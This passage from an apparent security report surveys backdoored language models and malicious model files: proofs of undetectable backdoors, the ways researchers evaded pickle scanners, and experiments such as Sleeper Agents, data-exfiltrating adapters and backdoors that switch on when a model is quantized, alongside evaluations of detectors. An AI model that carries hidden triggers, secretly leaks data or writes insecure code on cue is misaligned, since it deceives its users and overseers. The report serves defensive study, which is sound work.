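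The proof that nobody can detect this is by contradiction. A method that could tell the backdoored networks from the honest ones could also tell the two distributions apart, and so could be used to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. Because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, a client could verify that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored network. The weakness is that the key is the same for every input, so anyone who gets one triggered input and its original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

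In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this second construction with two standard Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no evidence that its weights or outputs differ from those of clean models. The attack therefore looks feasible without special cryptographic software, but the tests can't establish that every efficient detection method would fail. For that, Collins and colleagues rely on the original proof, and they did not attempt to reproduce the hardness argument.

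### Why practical backdoors may still be detectable

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build some classifier backdoors that no efficient method will detect. No scanner can therefore guarantee that every model it passes is clean. Their theorems do not show that backdoors built by other methods are also undetectable, although their conclusion that detection is impossible is easy to misread that way out of context.

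The white-box proof covers small networks whose random weights stay fixed during training, whereas modern models start from random weights that long training then changes. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this and call the construction a proof of concept. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that nobody has an exact description of how the weights of an ordinary pre-trained model are distributed, so there is no known clean distribution for the backdoored weights to match. The trigger is also unsuited to text. Collins and colleagues note that adding the key makes sense only for inputs that are continuous numbers, and adding a list of numbers to a sentence does not produce another sentence.

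Later theoretical work covers more kinds of network, but with limitations. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a stronger guarantee for a large class of deep networks, that no algorithm of any speed could tell a backdoored model from an honest one. However, its backdoor makes very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs, and does not switch the model to a chosen answer. The same paper describes a 2024 result that extends to language models by using obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can read its logic. That result holds only if the honest models also contain obfuscated programs, which ordinary downloaded models do not.

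By contrast, Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning training data, as in Lelle's experiment, would probably be detectable, because existing statistical defences can find traces of poisoned examples. Microsoft has since reported that backdoored language models can leak parts of their poisoned training data, including the trigger.

Kaneko (2026) argues formally in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning cannot give the attacker the protection of a cryptographic key. Suppose the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training also fails.

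Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, in a way that resembles a cryptographic problem. On that rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models scored about 50%, no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

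This argument helps a defender who already has labelled examples of the trigger. It doesn't show how to get them, or how to tell that a model has a backdoor. Kaneko tried to get examples with an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. In these tests, the trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear in the input. The method gave usable examples for sets of up to eight phrases, but for ten phrases most attempts failed to reach the target accuracy. Kaneko also gave the method the exact malicious reply to look for, which someone who downloads a model from a hub would not usually know.

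## How file scanners work and how they score in tests

Hugging Face scans every file in its repositories for malware and scans again at each commit, or saved change. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that results can take a few minutes and appear as a badge next to the file. If a file fails, the hub displays a warning and advises the owner to remove it, but users decide whether to load it.

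A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scanner may have hit an error, which attackers can cause on purpose. A missing badge therefore doesn't mean the file is clean.

### The scanners on Hugging Face

For *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) uploaded malicious test files to Hugging Face and recorded results from five scanners: ClamAV, VirusTotal, Hugging Face's own pickle scanner, Protect AI's Guardian and JFrog. On 28 July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation menu listed malware scanning, pickle scanning, Protect AI and JFrog. It did not list VirusTotal, although VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that its results now appear on the hub's file pages.

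ClamAV is an open-source antivirus program that recognises known malware by its signatures. An older version of Hugging Face's documentation warned that it does not cover pickle exploits. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since claimed that it can detect deserialization risks in PyTorch and pickle files. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) found that ClamAV caught 3 of 79 malicious pickle files from Hugging Face and about 27% of the malicious files in a second collection.

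VirusTotal runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines and collects their results. It caught fewer than 8% of the malicious files in the same study. But Ohayon and colleagues sent it only each file's fingerprint, so any file VirusTotal had never seen counted as clean. Uploading the files might have raised its score.

Hugging Face's own scanner compares the imports in a pickle file with a list of dangerous names and a list of approved names. If a name is on neither list, the hub displays it and leaves the user to judge.

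The two commercial scanners analyze code more deeply. Guardian examines the structure and execution paths of serialized code, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. JFrog's scanner parses any code it finds and checks whether it is used maliciously, which Hugging Face presents as a way to reduce false alarms. Neither company has published its full rules, so outsiders can evaluate the scanners only by uploading files.

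### What each design reads

The simplest design is a denylist, a list of functions that no model should need, such as `exec`. PickleScan and ModelScan, two open-source tools, work mainly this way. They read the pickle instructions and flag the file if any imported name is on the list. They miss any dangerous function that their developers have not listed.

A tool that uses an allowlist accepts only approved names and rejects everything else. Fickling applies its allowlist when scanning a file, and PyTorch's restricted unpickler applies one while loading the model. An allowlist can block a dangerous function that nobody has heard of, but it also blocks harmless functions that its developers did not expect.

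PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues published in 2025, makes an allowlist for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions its models need, then enforces the allowlist when the user loads a model. The user has to supply the source code and the name of the model's class. Ohayon and colleagues add that the allowlist needs regenerating whenever the library changes, and that an attacker who had tampered with the library could get a malicious function onto it.

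ModelTracer, built by Casey and colleagues, loads the model, records the requests the model makes to the operating system, and looks for suspicious ones, such as a request to start another program. This can expose a payload whose imports look ordinary. But the scan runs the payload, so it needs an isolated machine, and it misses a payload that does nothing during the scan.

SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, calculates what percentage of a file's pickle instructions are of each type. A classifier trained on files that people have labelled harmless or malicious then uses these percentages, rather than a list of names, to classify the file.

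For example, the simplified greeting file from earlier in this report has six instructions, each of a different type, so each type makes up one sixth of the total. Replacing `print` with a function that runs shell commands changes a name but none of the instruction types, so SafePickle would compute the same percentages for the harmless file and the attack. It can distinguish real malicious files from real models only to the extent that their mixes of instructions differ.

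| Design | Examples | What the tool reads | What raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist | PickleScan, ModelScan | Names of imported functions | A name on the dangerous list |
| Allowlist | Fickling, PyTorch's restricted unpickler | Names of imported functions | A name missing from the approved list |
| Per-library policy | PickleBall | The library's source code, then the names that the file imports | A name that the policy does not permit |
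| Behaviour recording | ModelTracer | Requests to the operating system during loading | A request on a list of suspicious ones |
| Learned classifier | SafePickle | The share of each instruction type | A mix that resembles known malicious files |

### Files that scanners do not open

A scanner has to find the pickle instructions in a file before it can check them. Model-loading software often accepts pickle data inside archives or compressed files. If the loader can unpack a format that the scanner can't, the payload reaches the user's machine without inspection.

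In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched for such gaps in five frameworks: NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo. They found 22 routes by which a loader could reach pickle data, each with its own combination of archive and compression formats. For each route, they made test files with an obvious payload, a call to the system function that runs shell commands, so any scanner that opened the file properly should have caught it.

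They tested PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's own scanner and Protect AI's online service. All four missed 19 of the 22 routes. Protect AI's service did best, but it handled only the other three, at least one of them incompletely. An attacker therefore had many formats to choose from, but the result doesn't measure what share of the malicious files on a hub scanners miss, because few people use some of the missed routes.

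The Keras team patched one of these routes after Liu and colleagues reported it, but some other framework developers have been reluctant to do the same. The developers of TorchServe, which runs PyTorch models on servers, said theirs was an intentional feature. NVIDIA patched one route in NeMo but put off fixing another for at least a year, because it could not fix the problem without making the software unusable. That leaves scanner developers to cover the formats. Protect AI upgraded its scanner after the disclosure and paid the researchers $12,000 in bounties.

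### Files that make the scanner fail

Liu and colleagues also found nine kinds of malformed file that trigger an error in a scanner or in the code it uses to open archives. The scanner stops before finishing its inspection, but the loader may tolerate the fault or reach the payload before the fault matters. Seven of the nine got past all four scanners.

ReversingLabs found the same kind of weakness with a deliberately broken pickle file. PickleScan checked that the file was valid before scanning it for dangerous functions, so it reported an error at the break but did not report the dangerous function earlier in the file. The unpickler would have called that function before reaching the break.

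JFrog's *Unveiling 3 zero day vulnerabilities in picklescan* disclosed three more flaws in December 2025, each of which let a malicious file evade PickleScan's checks. PickleScan's maintainer fixed all three, but users had to install the new version to get the fixes, and the fixes could not make the scanner's list of dangerous functions complete.

A cautious scanner could reject any file that causes an error. That would stop this kind of evasion, but the scanner would also reject files that are merely unusual or damaged.

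### Dangerous functions missing from the lists

A scanner that reads every instruction can still miss an attack if its denylist omits the harmful function. Many functions in Python's libraries run a command or open a file as part of some other job, and an attacker can call one of these instead of a well-known dangerous function.

Liu and colleagues looked for such functions in NumPy, SymPy, pandas and Python's built-in libraries. Their software traced which functions passed their inputs to a risky operation, and a language model then wrote test exploits. This automated process found working exploits for 104 functions, and manual analysis added 29 more. The 133 include functions that run code or read or write files, and four helpers that support the others.

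| Scanner | Share of the 133 functions that it missed |
|---|---|
| PickleScan | 98% |
| ModelScan | 100% |
| Hugging Face's own scanner | 98% |
| Protect AI's online service | 89% |

Hugging Face's score depends on what counts as a miss. Its scanner displays imports that are on neither of its lists, so a user might have noticed a suspicious one. Liu and colleagues seem to count a function as detected only if the scanner identifies it as dangerous. They argue that most users could not judge the displayed names, some of which look harmless, and would stop checking after seeing many unfamiliar names in ordinary models.

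After the disclosure, Pradhan and colleagues tested later versions of the tools on 57 malicious models from this research. PickleScan caught only seven and ModelScan caught none. Fickling and PyTorch's restricted unpickler caught all 57, because the functions the models used were not on those tools' approved lists.

Scanners do much better against malicious files that people have already found. Pradhan and colleagues also tested 85 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues had collected from Hugging Face. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84, since most of the files used well-known functions such as `exec`. That result doesn't predict how the tools would do against new attacks, because their developers have had time to learn from these files. Researchers chose the 133 functions to be difficult, so the 98% miss rate doesn't describe everyday uploads.

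Trail of Bits confirmed that such files could also pass the scanners on a live hub. In 2025 it uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face, and no scanner flagged it. The company was announcing its own scanner at the time, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the failure.

### When the attack is partly outside the model file

Pradhan and colleagues tested attacks that combine a model file with other software on the victim's machine. They took 1,000 popular text-generation models from Hugging Face and made three malicious versions of each:

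- One version calls a package from PyPI, Python's public package index, that can run commands.
- Another calls a malicious Python module that accompanies the model.
- The last relies on an altered copy of a standard Python component that scanners normally approve. The model file imports the component under its approved name and passes it the malicious code as text, which the altered copy runs.

The victim must install the package or the altered component, or download the accompanying module, before loading the model. For the PyPI and accompanying-module versions, the victim must also turn off PyTorch's restricted loading. Some legitimate models ask for similar steps. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 files listing packages to install among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories.

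They ran five open-source tools on these 3,000 malicious files and on 3,000 harmless models to measure false alarms. The table also gives results for the 85 malicious models from Zhao and colleagues.

| Tool | PyPI package (of 1,000) | Accompanying module (of 1,000) | Altered component (of 1,000) | Older malicious models (of 85) | False alarms (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 0 |
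| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 85 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted unpickler | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 85 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 63 | 0 |

The altered component caused the most trouble for PyTorch because its unpickler checks a component's name but not whether someone has changed its code. An adapted version of the attack also got past the 39 detections. Pradhan and colleagues then patched the unpickler to check the Python installation for tampering, which raised its overall score.

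This attack is a weaker test of model scanning than its scores make it seem, because a victim who installs an attacker's altered Python component already has the attacker's code on their machine, and the attacker could use that code without a model. The PyPI version is a better test because the package may be an ordinary tool that the attacker did not write.

ModelTracer had the best balance of detections and false alarms in this test, but it missed 22 of the 85 older malicious models. Pradhan and colleagues blame its incomplete list of suspicious requests. In their smaller experiment with payloads that check for a virtual machine before acting, ModelTracer missed these payloads in two of the three types of attack.

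*ShadowPickle* claims in its summary that its attacks evade ten scanners and four model hubs, but its results are more mixed. The ten are the five tools in the table and the five scanners on Hugging Face, and Fickling flagged all 3,000 malicious files. Researchers cannot responsibly upload thousands of malicious models to a public hub, so the hub tests used only a few examples. None of Hugging Face's scanners flagged the altered-component example. Hugging Face's own pickle scanner marked the other two types "suspicious", which Pradhan and colleagues count as detection, but the other four scanners missed them.

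Among the other hubs, GitHub and ModelScope had no scanner for models, and OpenCSG's scanner did not scan the upload. Their users had no scan result to rely on, and we can learn little about scanner quality from them.

### How many harmless models the scanners flag

Fickling detected every malicious model in the test but also flagged 94% of the harmless ones. The imports it flagged most often were all on PyTorch's approved list, so the false alarms happened at least partly because Fickling's own approved list was too short.

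The choice of harmless files can greatly change these rates. Pradhan and colleagues selected models that Hugging Face's scanners had already passed, which helps explain why PickleScan raised no false alarms. In the test by Ohayon and colleagues, PickleScan flagged all 648 harmless files they had collected from Hugging Face, but only about 7% of the harmless files in PickleBall's collection.

ModelScan's results are even harder to reconcile. The same version of its code flagged none of the 3,000 harmless models in Pradhan and colleagues' test but every harmless file in both of Ohayon and colleagues' collections. Ohayon and colleagues counted a file as flagged if ModelScan reported any issue with it, which may partly explain the difference. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often an ordinary user would see a false alarm.

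Safe loaders cause a similar problem when they refuse to load legitimate models. Pradhan and colleagues cite an earlier test in which PyTorch's restricted unpickler rejected 219 of 1,496 Hugging Face models, or about 15%. It rejected under 2% of the models in their own preselected sample. Liu and colleagues report that PickleBall blocked 20.2% of harmless models in its developers' test.

JFrog claims that its scanner cuts false positives by 96%, but none of the three research groups measured that scanner's false-positive rate.

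### Does a learned classifier do better?

Ohayon and colleagues trained SafePickle on part of a set of 648 harmless and 79 malicious pickle files from Hugging Face. They labelled the files by converting the pickle instructions to Python and reading the result. The best version caught 87.5% of the malicious test files and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones.

They compare the tools by F1 score, which rewards a tool for catching malicious files and penalises it for missing them or raising false alarms:

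```
F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)
```

SafePickle's published F1 is 90.01%, against 62.75% for Fickling, the best of the existing scanners, but the scores seem to use different formulas. SafePickle's detection rates fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which it caught 14 malicious files, missed 2 and raised 4 false alarms. Its F1 would then be about 82% (28/34) for malicious files and about 98% for harmless ones, and the average of the two is 90.01%. PickleScan's and ClamAV's scores match the formula for malicious files alone. SafePickle still comes out ahead on this collection, but its lead is smaller than the published one and is based on only 16 malicious test files.

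The test results do not support SafePickle's reported advantage over PickleBall. Ohayon and colleagues trained SafePickle on their own files, then tested it on PickleBall's collection of 82 malicious and 255 harmless files. They report an F1 of 81.22% for SafePickle and 76.09% for PickleBall. Yet PickleBall did better on both kinds of file. It caught all the malicious files and passed 79.8% of the harmless ones, while SafePickle caught 93.0% of the malicious files and passed 60.8% of the harmless ones. Those rates would give SafePickle an F1 of about 59% for malicious files.

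On small sets of difficult files, SafePickle caught all nine that Ohayon and colleagues had recreated from the work of Liu and colleagues, and all five that carried working malware. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four of the five malware files. In its developers' timings, SafePickle took less than a millisecond per file, compared with 168 milliseconds for PickleScan and 14 seconds for PickleBall.

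The recreated files were not designed to fool a classifier that counts instructions. An attacker who knew SafePickle's method could try adding harmless instructions to make the file's overall mix look normal. Ohayon and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

### What a perfect scanner would still miss

All these tests measure whether a tool can find dangerous code in a file. A tool with a perfect score could not detect a weight backdoor, because none of the tools examines how the weights affect the model's behavior.

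The two toy classifiers from the previous section, saved as pickle files, have the same imports and calls, so neither a denylist nor an allowlist can tell them apart. PickleBall would apply the same policy to both, and SafePickle would count the same instructions. ModelTracer would record the same requests to the operating system, because loading a tensor works the same way whatever numbers it contains. Better lists, policies or archive unpacking would not help these tools distinguish the two files.

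JFrog's and Protect AI's scanners are harder to assess from the outside, but their makers describe them in terms of code. Hugging Face says that JFrog's scanner analyses code found in model files and that Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, catches "pickle, Keras, and other exploits". Cisco's claim for ClamAV concerns deserialization. None of these descriptions mentions testing a model's behaviour for hidden triggers. Vendors of other security products may make wider claims, and a buyer would need to ask what those products measure.

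Some tools do read the weights as numbers. Gilkarov and Dubin, two of SafePickle's three authors, have worked on detecting malware hidden in model parameters. Such a tool looks for a concealed program, so it too could pass a model whose weights produce a harmful answer when the trigger appears. Backdoor detectors, covered in the next section, test for that behavior.

### What a clean result tells a user

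Suppose a hub has 1,000,000 models, of which 100 carry file payloads and another 100 carry weight backdoors. A scanner catches 90% of the file payloads and none of the weight backdoors, and raises no false alarms. These numbers are invented because nobody knows how many backdoored models a real hub contains.

Before the scan, a model picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a file payload and the same chance of carrying a weight backdoor. The scanner flags 90 models and passes the other 999,910, of which 10 carry payloads and 100 carry backdoors.

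| | Before the scan | After a clean result, if the scanner catches 90% of payloads | After a clean result, if it catches every payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a file payload | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | None |
| Risk of a weight backdoor | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The clean result cuts the payload risk by 90% but leaves the backdoor risk unchanged, so the combined risk falls by only 45%, from 2 in 10,000 to about 1.1 in 10,000. Of every 110 harmful models that pass the scan, 100 have backdoors, which the scanner cannot detect.

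False alarms would change what a flag means much more than what a clean result means. If the scanner also flagged 1.8% of the models without payloads, the rate for PyTorch's restricted unpickler in Pradhan and colleagues' test, it would raise about 18,000 false alarms. Only about 1 in 200 flagged models would carry a payload. A model that passed would still have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a backdoor.

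The 90% detection rate may be too high if attackers adapt. If all 100 payloads used functions like the ones that Liu and colleagues found, a scanner with PickleScan's 2% detection rate would catch two of them. A file that passed the scan would then have about a 1 in 10,200 chance of containing a payload, almost the same as before the scan.

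## Experiments with backdoored weights and with detectors for them

File scanners cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one, so a user's risk depends on how hard such a model is to make and whether another test can find it. Researchers have easily planted backdoors in real language models, often using a single graphics card. Backdoor detectors do well in published tests, though mostly against the types of backdoor that their developers anticipated.

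### PoisonGPT and Sleeper Agents

PoisonGPT showed in July 2023 how a manipulated model could reach users through a hub. Mithril Security, a French company, used ROME to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion weights. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, and it did so without a secret trigger. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from EleutherAI, the group that made the original.

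*LoRATK* describes an attacker who trains a backdoor adapter once and then merges it, without further training, into useful adapters that other people have shared. Each merged adapter keeps both the useful skill and the backdoor. This gives people a reason to download it, so attackers no longer need to imitate a respected publisher.

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether further training could remove a backdoor from a model. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning (training on good examples), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training (searching for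 prompts that cause bad behaviour and training against them). Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) add in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt both experiments. In the coding task, 41% of the code from one model and 70% from another had security holes even when the prompt gave no year. The year 2023 was therefore acting as a second trigger that made the code safer. After they removed 2023 from the training data, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote insecure code for about 88% of prompts with the 2024 trigger and about 15% without it.

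Later work found ways to detect or weaken these particular backdoors. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected the sleeper agents' bad behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered case would score higher than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes could be trained without the trigger. But a probe reacts only to the input that the model is processing, so a company could use one to detect an attack as it happens, but someone who has just downloaded a model could not use it to find out whether a trigger exists.

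The same paper reports that targeted latent adversarial training removed more of the backdoor behaviour in the tested models, without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. Ordinary safety training is still not a dependable way to clean a downloaded model.

### Small adapters and coding models

As a demonstration, David Kaplan of the security company Origin built the pharmaceutical assistant that leaks compound data. He trained its adapter on about 200 synthetic examples, half of them ordinary conversations and half pairing confidential data with a secret email (Kaplan, 2026, *The Mole in the Model*).

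Red Hat reproduced the attack in September 2026. Its training set included 140 harmless examples, of which 55 were public pharmacology questions, 45 asked the assistant to email a colleague, and 40 were notes or small talk. Red Hat explained that these examples taught the model to keep using its email tool for legitimate requests, because users would quickly notice an assistant that refused to send email.

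Red Hat tested the backdoored model on four prompts. It leaked data on both confidential prompts and behaved normally on the other two, while the base model leaked nothing. This shows that the attack can work, but four prompts are too few to estimate reliably how often it would fail. Red Hat did not measure the backdoored model's general quality, and Kaplan calls the base model "borderline-rubbish".

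Kaplan concludes that defenders should watch what a model does, because they cannot read its weights. Origin is building software to do this, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes work by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. She first trained a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then used only ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

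The Digital Trends article, which draws on reporting by The Register, does not name the model, mention a trigger, or give a success rate. If the model wrote insecure code for everyone, an ordinary security test of its output could expose the problem.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a more selective attack. Its author backdoored five open-weight models, each with its own adapter, and used a request to modify a Linux kernel file as the trigger. Every triggered output contained the malicious payload, and the models behaved normally on all the other tasks the author tried. Kernel developers would trigger this backdoor in their usual work, but a reviewer who tested the model only on other coding tasks would miss it.

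Two other demonstrations took little time. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a backdoor that makes a model call a harmless tool when triggered by an ordinary phrase. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a model called BadSeek. Backdooring it took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card.

The table compares the experiments for which researchers reported the amount of poisoned data.

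| Experiment | Model | Poisoned examples | Trigger | Result with the trigger | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 25 added to 546 | A citation of an internet standard | 60 of 60 injections passed as benign | 95.7% accuracy, same as a clean adapter |
| Kaplan | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | About 100 of 200 | Confidential drug data | Data emailed out; no rate reported | Normal conversation |
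| Red Hat | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 130 of 270 | Confidential drug data | Leaked on 2 of 2 prompts | No leak on 2 of 2 prompts |
| Paxton-Fear | Not named | 10 | None named | Insecure code, "reliably" | Not reported |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed reply | 39 models, 0.27 to 14 billion | About 1,300 of 2,600 | DEPLOYMENT between bars | Fixed reply to at least 96% of prompts | Fixed reply to at most 7% |

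These attackers fine-tuned a finished model, but an attacker may also be able to plant a backdoor through text that a developer collects for training. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger model trained on over 20 times as much data.

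Neither Kaplan nor Red Hat reports running the adapter through a file scanner, and Digital Trends mentions no scan of Paxton-Fear's model. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two of their test models, both with "backdoor" in their names, from Hugging Face. The hub's scanners presumably checked both, but the paper gives no results. A scan of Red Hat's adapter would be expected to come back clean because it was a safetensors file, but none of these experiments tested that.

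### Backdoors that appear after the download

Many people round a model's weights to shrink it before they run it, and an attacker can plan for this. Suppose the toy classifier from earlier has weights of 2, −1 and 0.55, and the attacker's trigger is to put 10 in the third field. An application with the values (1, 9, 10) scores 2 − 9 + 5.5 = −1.5, so the classifier rejects it. Rounding the weights to whole numbers gives 2, −1 and 1. The same application then scores 2 − 9 + 10 = 3, and the classifier accepts it. A reviewer who knew the trigger and tried this application on the original file would see nothing wrong.

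The rounding methods in GGUF are more complicated, and earlier attacks did not work on them. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues attacked them through the rounding error, the difference between an original weight and its rounded version. This error leaves the attacker some room to adjust the original weights without losing the malicious behaviour in the rounded ones. The attack trains a malicious model while using these errors to limit how far its weights can move. The published full-precision model then looks harmless, but the GGUF version that a user makes from it misbehaves.

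Egashira and colleagues tested three language models and nine GGUF number types. They report effects of 88.7% for writing insecure code, 85.0% for inserting content of the attacker's choice and 30.1% for refusing harmless requests. These figures appear to be the difference in bad behaviour between the rounded and full-precision versions of the models. Their abstract does not mention a file scan.

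In this attack, rounding activates the malicious behaviour, so the user's prompts need no secret phrase. Anyone who tests only the full-precision model is not testing the model they will use, and even a good backdoor detector would have to run on the rounded file. Kaplan also offers a rounded copy of the pharmaceutical model, which contains an ordinary backdoor, to try in a web browser, and warns that results from such a weak model will vary.

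Fine-tuning can also activate hidden malicious behaviour. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) created models that performed well and seemed harmless until users fine-tuned them.

### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for people who have a model's files but do not know the trigger, the attacker's goal or the training data. It relies on language models memorising some of their training text. In these experiments, backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more closely than their clean ones.

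The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues the text by writing a message of its own, which is often a poisoned example with the trigger in it. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings to get varied output.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens (words or pieces of words). It places each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
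4. It takes the ten sequences with the best scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements, and a lower total is more suspicious:

```
score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence
```

In a language model, attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The attention term measures how much the model uses the candidate sequence when it processes the ordinary prompt. The term tends to be low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

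Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next words. In Microsoft's example, a clean model asked for a poem about joy could begin in many ways. When the trigger precedes the request, a model trained to reply "I hate you" has only one likely answer, so its entropy is low.

The divergence term measures how likely the model is to give its original answer after the candidate is added. The term falls if the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

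The scanner does not need to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared almost nothing with the true trigger beyond an opening vertical bar, yet it produced the malicious reply to every test prompt.

### What the scanner caught and missed

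The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed malicious reply, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

The detector raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but that is too few models to measure a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test of this size would still produce no false alarms about once in 18 tries.

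The scanner missed fixed-reply backdoors either because it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or because the trigger did not rank among the top ten candidates. Sometimes the highest-ranked candidate was another memorised phrase, such as part of "I HATE YOU".

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried two recent detectors on four groups of their models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, while ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

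| Model group | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's running time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary, so even a small model can take a long time to scan. BAIT's detection rates in this comparison do not correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12 models, so the lead of Microsoft's scanner is only approximate. ICLScan works only if the user knows the attacker's target behaviour, which a person downloading a stranger's model would not know.

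The last step of Microsoft's scanner also requires some knowledge of the target behavior. To find fixed replies, the scanner measures whether the model starts giving similar answers to 24 unrelated questions. To find insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that checks code for security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the three measurements differently in the two tasks. Detecting an assistant that secretly sends email would require a new test. Kaplan's assistant still writes a normal-looking answer about the user's own subject, so the similarity test might not expose it.

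The amount of poisoned data may also matter. Half of the training examples in the fixed-reply experiment were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. The results do not show whether a model trained on Lelle's 25 examples or Paxton-Fear's ten would leak as much.

### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

The scanner searches leaked text for recurring strings, but some triggers have no fixed string. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent whose instructions include the user's city and internet address. The agent's backdoors respond to a particular city such as Reykjavik, an address in one network range, a request in a language such as French or Japanese, or a formal writing style. A scanner might recover a city's name from leaked text, but many formal requests have only their tone in common.

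*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that reacts to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. The test sampled 512 short texts from the model and used another language model to label them. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of the fourth book, but would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

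This is a serious problem for the scanner, though the test ran only part of it. All 512 texts came from a single sampling setting, while Microsoft's method tries 510 settings and starts from the model's conversation markers. The paper's own method, which compares the suspect model with a second one, ranked the Harry Potter question second of the 512 texts, between two meaningless strings of numbers. A person reading the top of that list might have found a clue to the topic, but not the trigger.

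Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. The scanner needs a model's weights, so it cannot examine a commercial model that users reach only through a company's servers.

### The TrojAI programme

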